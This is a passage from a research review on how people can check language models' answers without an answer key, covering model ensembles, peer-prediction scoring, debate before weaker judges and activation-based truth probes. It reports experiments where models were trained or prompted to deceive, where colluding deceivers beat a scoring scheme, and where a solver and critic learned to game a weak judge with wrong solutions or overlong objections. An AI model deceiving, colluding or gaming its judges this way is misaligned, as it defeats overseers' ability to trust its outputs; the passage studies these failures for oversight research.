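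No rule consistently beat a single answer. On the factual questions, weighting votes by expected popularity raised accuracy from 61% to 70% for one model and lowered it from 74% to 67% for another. With only 100 questions, each figure has a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a small benefit. It provides stronger evidence that no rule helps everywhere. On the questions about future events, every rule did about as well as a coin toss.

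To test whether shared knowledge was causing the agreement, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models questions with no right answer. They showed the models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models still agreed well beyond chance, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The scale accounts for a model's tendency to choose one letter more often. Models can therefore agree for reasons unrelated to facts about the world.

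The study did not cover the leading closed models or open-ended answers. Hossain and colleagues' results, from a different task, suggest that leading models also share many of their errors. An older comparison, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), found a similar pattern in numerical forecasts. It reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

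### When a mixed panel helps

Combining models' answers helps most clearly when the models err in opposite directions. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) had three models estimate weights and prices from photographs. In one example, two models guessed a person's weight too low and the third too high, so the middle guess was closer than most. On average, the median of one guess from each model beat 68% of individual guesses. Sampling the same model at higher temperatures brought no significant benefit. Numerical estimates suit this method because high and low errors can cancel, which wrong votes on a yes-or-no question cannot do.

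Other gains depend on knowing which models to trust. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained a program to choose among three small models' answers based on the similarity of the answers and each model's confidence and past performance. The program beat the best of the three by 4.6 percentage points and a majority vote by 8.1. But it learned from about 3,200 questions with known answers, so the method can extend an answer key but not replace one. *A Bayesian Approach Towards Crowdsourcing the Truths from LLMs* estimates each model's reliability along with the truth of the answers, and reports better results than rival methods on three sets of factual questions.

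Some reports of success measure agreement between models rather than correctness. Mousavi Davoudi, Shafiee Fard and Amiri-Margavi (2025), in *Collective Reasoning Among LLMs*, had four models take turns writing advanced probability questions for the other three. They called a consensus reliable if it matched the answer of the model that wrote the question. The consensus would therefore still count as reliable if all four models misunderstood the question in the same way.

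For a person checking one answer, disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. If two models give incompatible answers, at least one is wrong and the question needs more work. Comparing their answers can expose guesses that change from one attempt to the next, as well as mistakes that one model makes consistently but the other doesn't. If the models agree, they may both be making the same mistake.

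### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Peer prediction comes from economics, where researchers wanted to reward people for honest answers that nobody could check. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapted it to language models. The method needs a question, at least two models that answer it, and another model that tries to predict the answers. Qiu and colleagues call this last model the expert, but it can be tiny, and "predictor" describes its job better.

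In each round, one answering model is the source and another is the target. The predictor first estimates how likely the target's answer is, then reads the source's answer and estimates again. The source earns

log Pr(target's answer, given source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

Suppose the predictor gives the target's answer a probability of 0.2 at first and 0.5 after reading the source's answer. The source then scores ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. It would have scored about −0.69 if the probability had fallen to 0.1, and zero if the probability had not changed. The models then swap roles until every pair has had a turn, and each model's final score is the sum of its scores as a source.

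The idea is that a well-informed answer helps predict other answers, including bad ones. Someone who understands a trick question can often guess how others will fall for it. This makes more sense for long answers than for single words, and answers in the experiments were typically 300 to 1,000 words long and included reasoning.

Qiu and colleagues rely on a theorem that no model can raise its expected score by altering its answer if all the others report honestly. The theorem assumes that each model has a private answer, which it can report honestly or alter, and that all the models, including the predictors, start with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of private answers is. Game theorists call such a situation an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. Roughly, this is because altering an answer can't add information about what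 another participant will report, and may destroy some.

Models with different training are unlikely to start with identical beliefs, and Qiu and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic. They prove a second theorem that allows beliefs to differ. It shows that honesty is approximately the best strategy if the panel is large and all its members come from the same broad population. Neither theorem covers models that coordinate their lies.

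#### What the experiments found

In the training experiment, the researchers first taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to deceive, using 50,000 false answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. This second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the predictor had only 135 million parameters and no special training. Training on the verdicts of a judge that simply rated each answer worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

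A second experiment varied the size of the predictor. The answering models were copies of the same model, some instructed to be honest and others to deceive. An ordinary judge did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction became better at separating honest from deceptive models as the size gap grew, and still worked when the answering models were more than 100 times the predictor's size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak predictor can't work out the answer alone and has to rely on the source, so a misleading source harms its predictions more and loses more points. The honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the combination of models.

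Collusion was a problem in practice as well as in theory. With four answering models and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, a lone deceiver lost points, but two or three deceivers gained them. A smaller predictor sometimes favoured the honest models even when most of the panel was lying.

#### Honest reports of a false belief

The theorem concerns whether models report what they believe. It offers no protection against false beliefs, because the scoring formula doesn't include the correct answer. Suppose that most models on a panel believe Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and that the predictor gives a 60% chance that the target will answer "Philadelphia". If a source answers "Philadelphia", the predictor's estimate rises to 80% and the source scores 0.29. If the source correctly answers "Harrisburg", the estimate falls to 40% and it scores −0.41.

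Peer prediction addresses what this report calls known falsehoods. It discourages a model from withholding information, but it does not correct a consistent mistake that models share, and may reward it. The measurements are consistent with this. With predictors of 135 million and 500 million parameters, the scores of individual answers correlated only weakly with correctness (0.10 and 0.19). With predictors of 3 and 7 billion parameters, the correlation was slightly negative, while a 7-billion-parameter judge that simply rated the answers reached 0.24.

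The results also varied by subject. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, about zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where the more accurate models tended to score lower. A user would need to know in advance which kind of subject a question belonged to. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several predictors on a small set of questions with known answers to choose one, which again requires an answer key.

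### Arguing in front of a weaker judge

Votes and scores leave out the reasons behind an answer. A non-expert who can't solve a problem may still recognize a wrong step in a solution if somebody points to it.

Cross-examination is one way to draw out reasons. A second model questions the first about its claim and looks for contradictions. If the claim is that Noto plays baseball, the questions might cover his team, league and years of play. This can expose a guess, because invented details tend to change, or a known falsehood, if it contradicts the model's other outputs. It would miss a mistaken belief if the model's answers about it were consistent.

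In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a weaker judge, human or machine, picks the winner. Irving and colleagues proposed this method in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Its proponents hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly, which would give the model with the true answer an advantage.

Prover-verifier training is meant to make the answers themselves easier to check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes 2024 work in which Kirchner and colleagues repeatedly trained a "prover" model to write solutions that a small "verifier" model could assess. The aim was legible reasoning, which doesn't guarantee a true conclusion. The verifier must also learn to recognize correct solutions, and in the 2024 work it learned from mathematics problems with known answers.

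#### When debate beat a single adviser

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. This resembles a person asking a chatbot a question. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises the early experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023), Khan and colleagues (2024) and Kenton and colleagues (2024), in which judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Many of the human judges' errors under consultancy arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

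There are two reasons for caution about these results. The consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, which real advisers presumably don't do. In the most successful experiments, the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see, so part of the benefit came from having someone quote it. Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too. Gains were smaller in the 2024 experiments led by Kenton, which included mathematics, coding and logic problems with nothing hidden from the judge.

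Elasky and colleagues removed both advantages. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its solution. A second instance of the same model, the critic, then said whether it agreed. A weaker judge could see everything and marked the solution as right or wrong. Adding the critic helped in three of five combinations of models, by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point measure that balances performance on right and wrong solutions. Most of the gain came from catching errors. In those three combinations, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges didn't reject many more right ones.

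Debate made no measurable difference in the other two combinations. The critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's objections without checking them. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible, because a judge can test a specific input on which the critic says a program fails, whereas an unchecked objection only shows that another model disagrees.

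Further rounds of rebuttal added nothing, so one independent critique was enough. In preliminary tests, letting the judge ask questions made no significant difference to accuracy either, which is modest evidence against relying on cross-examination. Somebody checking an answer at home can use a simple version of debate by giving the answer to a second capable model, asking for a specific flaw, and then checking that flaw. All of this evidence comes from problems where a program could confirm the right answer.

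#### People as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that tested 507 people on scientific and technological subjects few of them would know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate or questioned a single adviser, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the adviser. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the people started with a mistaken view of the subject.

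Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, a statistically significant change. It went from 51.3% to 48.8% after people talked to the adviser, who argued for the false statement in half of the sessions. The gain from debate is less impressive because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so switching answers at random would also have improved its accuracy.

Combining several people's judgments worked better. When the researchers pooled small groups' judgments in a confidence-weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another brought no further improvement. Confidence was also a useful guide. Judgments made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but they made up only about a quarter of the total.

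Reading debates raised the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance, and a small Gemma model's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. An automated debate with a weak judge can therefore be less accurate than asking the judge directly.

#### When the false case won

Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts. On panels of three copies of the same model, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7% of the time. Yet before the discussion, the lone judges with the right answer had been slightly more confident on average (81.5 out of 100, against 78.7 for those with the wrong one). On panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, the pattern reversed: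 judges in the minority gave up the right answer 11.1% of the time and switched to it 27.8% of the time. The researchers had set the judges' starting beliefs through instructions, so these results may reflect how models follow instructions more than how persuasive false arguments are. Still, they suggest that discussion among copies of one model is a poor way to find its mistakes.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which language models argued for true or false claims. When people had little confidence in their own view, the true and false cases were equally persuasive. False claims did worse only when people were already confident of the truth. In one experiment, human persuaders did significantly better when arguing for the truth, but AI persuaders did not. These results weaken the case for using debate to help non-experts,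 who by definition start out unsure. However, the conversations were one-sided, and an opponent might have restored some of the advantage of being right.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) provides some evidence for the hope behind debate, reporting that models were most persuasive when defending what they believed. This should make known falsehoods harder to defend, but it would also help a model defend a mistake it believes. If both debaters share the mistake, the one arguing for the truth has to argue against its own belief.

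A judge's weaknesses matter more when models train against it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) rewarded a solver model for writing mathematics solutions that a weaker judge accepted. The solver soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic, rewarded for persuading the judge to reject solutions, kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the solver's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%.

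But in early runs the critic exploited the judge in its own way, by writing longer and longer objections. It won on almost every problem, even though the solver's first answer was right on well over half of them. Limiting objections to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain a real error.

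## Do a model's activations show which statements are true?

Resampling, voting and debate rely mainly on what a model writes. A truth probe uses the model's activations instead, in the hope that they differ between true and false statements even on subjects where the user can't tell which are true. This requires access to the network itself, so in practice the user must either have an open model or be the company that runs the model.

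### How to build a truth probe

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each produces 4,096 numbers, called activations, for every word-piece. To build a probe, researchers run statements they already know to be true or false through the model and record the activations at one layer and one word-piece, often the full stop at the end. They then look for a set of 4,096 weights, called a direction, for which the weighted sum of the activations (the statement's score) is high for true statements and low for false ones.

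One way to find the weights is logistic regression, in which a program adjusts them step by step until the scores predict the labels as well as possible. A simpler way is to average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋

Suppose a model had only two activations instead of 4,096. "Paris is in France" gives (1, 4) and "Tokyo is in Japan" gives (3, 2), so the average for true statements is (2, 3). "Paris is in Japan" gives (−1, −2) and "Tokyo is in France" gives (−3, −4), so the average for false statements is (−2, −3). The difference is (4, 6). If a new statement, "Cairo is in Egypt", gives (1, 2), its score is 4 × 1 + 6 × 2, or 16. The two averages are equally far from zero on opposite sides, so a statement with a positive score is classified as true. With real data, researchers first subtract the overall average to put zero in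 the middle.

Many probes then use a formula to convert the score to a number from 0 to 1. The result looks like a probability, but Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out that this conversion doesn't calibrate the score. A 0.5 could mean that the model has no view on the statement or that the probe is bad at reading it.

Two probes can classify statements equally well but use different directions. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) compared probes by adding each one's direction to Llama 2 13B's activations while the model processed false statements. The difference-of-means direction closed 85% of the gap between the model's usual responses to false and true statements, while the logistic regression direction closed 33%. Marks and Tegmark suggest that logistic regression tilts its direction to avoid interference from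 other features in the training sentences, which can help it classify similar sentences but moves the direction away from truth.

Researchers also have to choose where in the text to read the activations. Marks and Tegmark ran a model on a sentence placing Toronto in Canada, then copied activations from that run, one at a time, into a run of the same sentence about Chicago, which made it false. Some of the copies that moved the model's verdict from false towards true came from the end of the sentence, so Marks and Tegmark took their readings there. For free-form answers, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that the most useful activations are at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". Reading there instead of at the last word-piece raised the AUROC for one Mistral model on trivia questions from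 0.71 to 0.85.

### Why easy facts might be enough

Labeling easy statements as true or false doesn't require an expert. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) turned rows from tables of facts into true sentences, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made false ones by substituting a value from another row, such as 34. Easy-to-hard generalization is the hope that a direction in a model's activations learned from such sentences marks truth in general, and so could also score a claim about hydrogen that only a physicist could check.

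There is some reason to expect a general truth direction. Azaria and Mitchell argue that a text is more likely to continue with a correction after "The sun orbits the Earth" than after a true statement, so a model can predict text better if its activations distinguish false statements from true ones. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues tested a related idea by training a very small model on text that grouped true statements together and false statements together. The model first memorised individual facts. Much later, its activations began to separate true statements from false ones, which improved its predictions. Because the model memorised the facts before this separation appeared, the experiment gives little reason to expect a signal about facts a model hasn't learned.

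### The early results

Azaria and Mitchell wrote 6,084 sentences on six topics. They trained a small neural network to tell true sentences from false ones using a model's activations on five topics, then tested it on the sixth, where guessing would be right half the time. On average, it was right 71% of the time with activations from OPT-6.7b and 83% with those from Llama 2 7B. These figures are for the best of five layers, and finding the best layer also requires labels. When OPT was shown a few labelled examples and asked directly whether a sentence was true, it was right about 54% of the time.

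The probe did worse on sentences that OPT itself had written. Three people checked 245 of these by searching the web. The best probe classified 64% correctly, or 71% after the researchers used some of the labelled sentences to choose a better cut-off. GPT-4 got 84% right when asked whether the sentences were true.

Marks and Tegmark found much better transfer between some very different kinds of statement. They trained probes on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and on "smaller than" versions. These probes were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words for the two larger Llama 2 models. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested whether wording alone could explain such results by training a classifier on the same sentences without any activations. The classifier scored 0.49 on the Spanish statements, where the probes had scored 0.97.

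The same comparison gives different results when the training sentences include only "larger than" and the test sentences only "smaller than". The wording-only classifier scored 0, as expected if it had matched particular pairs of numbers with "true", because swapping the adjective reverses the answer. The 13-billion-parameter model's probe scored 0.07, and the 70-billion-parameter model's probe scored 0.55, which is still little better than guessing. Larger models seem to have a more general direction.

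A probe might also detect whether text is likely, not whether it is true. Marks and Tegmark tested this with negated sentences, for which likelihood and truth often conflict. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most likely country is France, which makes the sentence false. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on such sentences, so likelihood can't fully explain the results. But all the facts were uncontroversial, so the experiment couldn't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed", a difference that matters when the model is wrong.

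Orgad and colleagues were less optimistic about a single truth direction. They used answer keys to label models' own answers as right or wrong on ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics and film reviews. A probe usually did well on new questions from the dataset it was trained on. On other datasets it mostly scored above 0.5, but it rarely beat a simple measure based on the model's output scores for the words of the answer. They also counted a completely reversed probe as a success because a researcher with labels can flip it, but someone without labels wouldn't know to do so. Probes transferred better between tasks that use similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions, and the researchers concluded that models have several skill-specific signals of truth.

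Their results also differed by type of error. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to predict the pattern of answers from the model's activations on a single one. The probes identified questions that produced many different answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions on which the model kept giving the same wrong answer, the AUROCs were only 0.59 to 0.67.

### Does "not" reverse the probe?

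Negation gives the simplest example of how a probe can look perfect and still be wrong. In the toy model above, suppose the first activation records whether a statement is true and the second records whether the city is in the country. The two always agree in sentences without "not", so the difference of means on such sentences gives weight to both, but they disagree when "not" is added.

| Statement | Activations | Score, trained without "not" | Score, trained on both kinds |
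|---|---|---|---|
| Rome is in Italy (true) | (2, 3) | 26 | 8 |
| Rome is in Peru (false) | (−2, −3) | −26 | −8 |
| Rome is not in Peru (true) | (2, −3) | −10 | 8 |
| Rome is not in Italy (false) | (−2, 3) | 10 | −8 |

The original probe gets both negated sentences wrong. Training on both kinds of sentence makes the second activation average out to zero, and the resulting direction, (4, 0), classifies all four sentences correctly.

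In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found the same reversal in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes at every layer on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". By layer 4, the probes were nearly perfect on new sentences of that kind. On negated sentences, however, probes from layers 4 to 10 had AUROCs near 0, meaning they ranked almost every false sentence above the true ones. Testing these probes only on sentences without "not" would have missed the problem. Probes from the middle layers worked well on both kinds of sentence.

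*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found signs of a similar problem in probes at shallow layers, which appeared to rely on pairs of words such as "correct" and "wrong" in the instructions. Better methods can largely solve the problem of negation for simple facts. *Social Priors* (2026) used a method that allows for negation when fitting the truth direction. For Qwen3-32B, this method perfectly separated true from false in both affirmative and negated sentences. On 200 new statements run through each of 15 models, its AUROC was between 0.94 and 1.00. But when the cut-off was strict enough to accept only 1% of false statements, the method typically recognised only half of the true ones.

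The text around a statement can also affect how well a probe works. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the direction that best separated simple true statements from false ones changed almost completely, and probes trained without the question did much worse at some layers. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), probes trained on plain sentences also worked well in a chat format, with AUROCs of 0.92 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 for Qwen 3 8B. But the paper warns that these probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

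### From one subject to another

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how well probes transfer between kinds of truth. They collected statements about definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics, and trained a probe on each type using Llama 3.3 70B. Each probe also worked well on the other four types. This is encouraging for the idea of training probes on easy statements and using them on hard ones, though the types differed more in subject than in difficulty.

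The same probes failed almost completely on two other sets, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In one, the model answered a science or mathematics question, then answered again after a user claiming relevant expertise suggested an answer. The researchers counted a switch to the user's answer as a sycophantic lie. The labels therefore recorded honesty, which can differ from accuracy.

In the other set, the researchers prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. False statements were then what the user wanted, so the researchers labelled true statements as lies. On these labels, a probe that tracked literal truth would have scored near 0 and one that tracked the user's expectations near 1, but the actual score was close to neither.

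A probe trained on all the sets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have both general and specialised truth directions, and that a probe trained on one subject can pick up a mixture of the two. When they removed the general directions from the activations and trained new probes, these were still accurate on their own subjects but close to chance on others. High accuracy on the subject a probe was trained on therefore doesn't show that it has found a general direction.

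Joint training helps only with the kinds of statements that someone thought to include and could label. Ying and colleagues warn that even broadly trained probes may miss new kinds of deception. They also found that a geometric measure of similarity between two probes predicts almost exactly how well one will work on the other's subject. But the measure requires a probe trained on the new subject, so a user without labels for that subject can't use it to decide whether to trust an existing probe.

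Other studies have found that probes can fail on ordinary factual errors. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a probe for an 8-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.947 on general true and false statements. On the model's citations, some of them invented, it scored 0.434, slightly worse than guessing. The paper notes that the activations might still contain a signal of fabrication that this probe didn't find. The researchers also took the activations from a compressed copy of the model, rather than from the original that had written the citations.

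How well a probe works can depend as much on the model as on the subject of the questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained probes on each of three sets of questions and tested them on the other two. With a Llama model, the probes beat a baseline of always guessing the more common label by 18.9 percentage points on the set they were trained on and by 15.2 on the others. With Gemma and Qwen models, they did worse on average than that baseline on the other sets. Without labelled questions on the new subject, a user would have no obvious way to tell whether a probe still worked.

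### From easy questions to hard ones

Poulis and colleagues tested easy-to-hard generalization more directly by keeping the subject fixed and adding steps. Probes trained on single facts about cities still worked on sentences that joined two facts with "and". They also worked on "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", which a model can check without really counting. The probes did much worse when the list had five cities.

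Training on a slightly harder task didn't help. A probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city lists. A probe trained directly on five-city lists reached 0.82, so the activations contained useful information that the first probe missed. The pattern was the same in arithmetic. Probes trained on sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 did worse on two-step problems and worse still on three-step problems. Probes trained on two-step problems scored below 0.65 on three-step problems.

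These experiments used models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. The harder sentences were also longer, so length may account for some of the decline. The researchers didn't check whether the models could solve the harder problems, and a probe can't find an answer that the model never worked out. A larger model might therefore do better on these tasks, but someone would still have to test the probe on problems near that model's own limits, which are hard to label.

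### True, false or neither

A probe with only two classes labels every statement true or false, even statements about which the model has learned nothing. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore added a third class, "neither". Outsiders usually don't know exactly what a company's model was trained on, so they wrote statements with invented names to stand in for unknown facts, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They mixed these with true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, and tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

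The researchers first let ordinary two-way probes abstain. They used conformal prediction, which sets cut-offs from labelled examples so that the list of verdicts it returns contains the right one at least, say, 90% of the time. If the list contained both "true" and "false", or was empty, they counted the statement as "neither". The probes still often confidently labelled statements about invented places and drugs as true or false.

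The paper's method trains separate probes for true statements, false statements and statements that are neither, then combines their scores. It also searches the whole sentence for the most informative word-pieces. It separated the three classes better and transferred better between subjects. The directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, so a low truth score didn't imply a high falsehood score.

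A "neither" verdict is useful for questions a model can't answer because it avoids a forced guess between true and false. But an invented name may be easier to recognise than a real fact the model never learned. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that invented statements need further validation as a substitute for real gaps in knowledge.

### Long answers

Most of these tests use short, tidy sentences. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) tested probes on more realistic text written by models and reported scores of only about 0.41 to 0.65 for OPT and Llama, depending on the layer and test.

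Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) got better results in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* by training a probe directly on long answers. The probe scores each word-piece as the model writes it, to detect invented names, dates, citations and similar details. Each detail gets the highest score of any word-piece in it, because only part of the detail may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002".

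The labels came from Claude 4 Sonnet, which searched the web for each detail. The researchers counted a detail as invented if Claude found it unsupported or couldn't find enough information, so some obscure but true details may have the wrong label. A person who checked 50 labels agreed with 84% of them. In a separate test with errors planted in Wikipedia passages, the labelling system caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. Labelling mistakes affect both the probe's training and the measurement of its performance.

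On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy. Training small additions to the network along with the probe raised this to 0.90. That version caught about 72% of invented details while flagging 10% of genuine ones. In an answer with 100 details, 10 of them invented, it would flag about 7 invented details and 9 genuine ones.

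Obeso and colleagues also tested whether labels for short trivia answers, which are easier to produce, could replace labels for long answers. On long answers, probes trained only on short ones had AUROCs about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones, and adding more short examples didn't close the gap. When probes trained on long answers were tested on short ones, the gap was less than 0.05. The probes transferred surprisingly well to mathematics, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.88 for the 70-billion-parameter model, even though they hadn't been trained on wrong solutions.

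The probes also worked on text written by other models, usually scoring only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. Someone could therefore check a closed model's answer by running it through an open model and probing the open model's activations. However, every probe did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because the smaller model being probed lacked the knowledge to recognise what was true. The probes focus on invented details, so they can miss a false claim about how two real people or events are connected.

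Obeso and colleagues tried using the probe to make a model say "I don't know" when a score was too high. Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of a set of difficult factual questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter cut-offs made the remaining answers more reliable, but reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider the method too unreliable for practical use.

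### Checking a claim without looking it up

A probe can also check text that no model wrote. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) gave models single claims, without the question or document they came from, and compared 18 ways of scoring the claims. The nine datasets included rare facts, claims in 25 languages and statements taken from long answers.

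All but one of the methods that needed training used answers to one set of factual questions, labelled correct or incorrect by an automatic measure. Labels for the other datasets came from sources including human fact-checkers, simple tables and a larger Llama model. The researchers' own method, INTRA, learns which word-pieces in a claim to weight most heavily, scores the claim at each middle layer, and combines the scores, which avoids having to choose one layer for every subject.

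| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Asking GPT-4.1, without a search | 0.840 |
| Asking the small model, with web search results | 0.775 |
| INTRA | 0.733 |
| Asking the small model, without a search | 0.720 |
| Difference-of-means probe | 0.678 |

These figures, except GPT-4.1's, are averages over three models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. INTRA matched web search for Llama 3.1 8B and used about a twentieth of the computing time, but web search was clearly better for the other two models. INTRA did only slightly better than asking the model directly, though asking took more computation and often produced refusals when a claim wasn't in English. The difference-of-means probe did well on the kind of statement Marks and Tegmark had designed it for and poorly on claims from long answers.

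GPT-4.1 beat every method using the small models, just as GPT-4 had beaten Azaria and Mitchell's probe three years earlier. A person who can either probe a small model or ask a much larger one will probably do better by asking the larger one. Probing the larger model might work better still, but companies with leading closed models don't normally give users access to the models' activations.

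## Do activation probes follow the facts or the model's opinion?

A probe that separates true statements from false ones may be detecting whether they are true or only whether the model takes them to be true. The two usually coincide, because models are right about most of the simple facts that researchers use to train probes. If a model judges 90 out of 100 statements correctly, a probe that only reproduces the model's judgements will be wrong about the other ten, but the probe's 90% accuracy will look like good evidence that it detects truth.

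Like a lie detector, a probe that tracks the model's opinion might catch a statement the model judges false, but it would label any mistake the model consistently believes as true. High accuracy on ordinary test questions can't show whether a probe tracks the facts or the model's opinion, so researchers have looked for cases where the two conflict.

### When the model misjudges its own answer

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) collected such cases from four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered mathematics problems and questions about which actor played a film character. Lu then asked the model whether each answer was correct. In one illustration, a model answers that 14 × 14 is 197 and gives an 86% probability that this is right.

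The answers fall into four groups. Write A for the average activations of right answers that the model endorsed, B for right answers it rejected, C for wrong answers it endorsed, and D for wrong answers it rejected. Lu calculated two directions from these averages:

Self-judgement direction = [(A − B) + (C − D)] / 2

Correctness direction = [(A − C) + (B − D)] / 2

Their sum is A − D, the difference between endorsed right answers and rejected wrong ones. An ordinary probe learns something close to this difference if the model judges nearly all the training examples correctly. To see what can go wrong, suppose a model had only two activations, one that is 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and another that is 2 for endorsed answers and −2 for rejected ones.

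| Answer | Activations | Score on A − D | Score on self-judgement | Score on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, endorsed | (1, 2) | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Right, rejected | (1, −2) | −6 | −8 | 2 |
| Wrong, endorsed | (−1, 2) | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| Wrong, rejected | (−1, −2) | −10 | −8 | −2 |

The A − D probe gets the top and bottom rows right and the two middle rows wrong. It ranks the wrong answer that the model endorsed above the right answer that the model rejected, because the model's judgement of its own answer affects these activations more than correctness does.

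Real activations behaved much like this. Lu built a probe from the usual difference between the mean activations for right and wrong answers on one subject, without using the model's judgements, and tested it on the other subject. In all eight tests (four models, two directions of transfer), the probability that the probe ranked a wrong answer the model endorsed above a right answer it rejected was between 57% and 87%. Lu recorded the activations at the end of the answer, before asking the model for a judgement, so the probe could not have picked up a verdict already in the text.

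Calculating a separate correctness direction didn't help. On the conflict cases, the self-judgement direction transferred between subjects in all eight tests, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction scored between 0.17 and 0.44, so it tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. The same pattern appeared on exam questions from many subjects and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The scores were probably below chance because the two directions overlap in a real network, unlike in the table, so a direction built for correctness still picks up self-judgement. Even on the subject it came from, the correctness direction beat chance in only one of eight cases.

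However, Lu's sample is far from ordinary use. Lu sampled eight answers to each question, kept only questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, and chose one of each. Lu then discarded the pair unless the model was at least 70% sure of its judgement of each answer. For one Qwen model, this left 912 pairs from 17,856 film questions. The models also often misjudged their own answers in the remaining pairs. The same Qwen model endorsed 75% of its wrong answers in mathematics, and a Llama model rejected two-thirds of its right answers about films.

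The selection also excludes mistakes that a model makes on every attempt, because it includes only questions that the model answered correctly at least once. Lu's endorsed mistakes therefore meet only part of the definition of a stable mistake. Mistakes that a model makes every time are unlikely to be easier to detect, but the experiment doesn't test this, and it doesn't cover larger models or more complex probes.

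### Changing the belief while the facts stay the same

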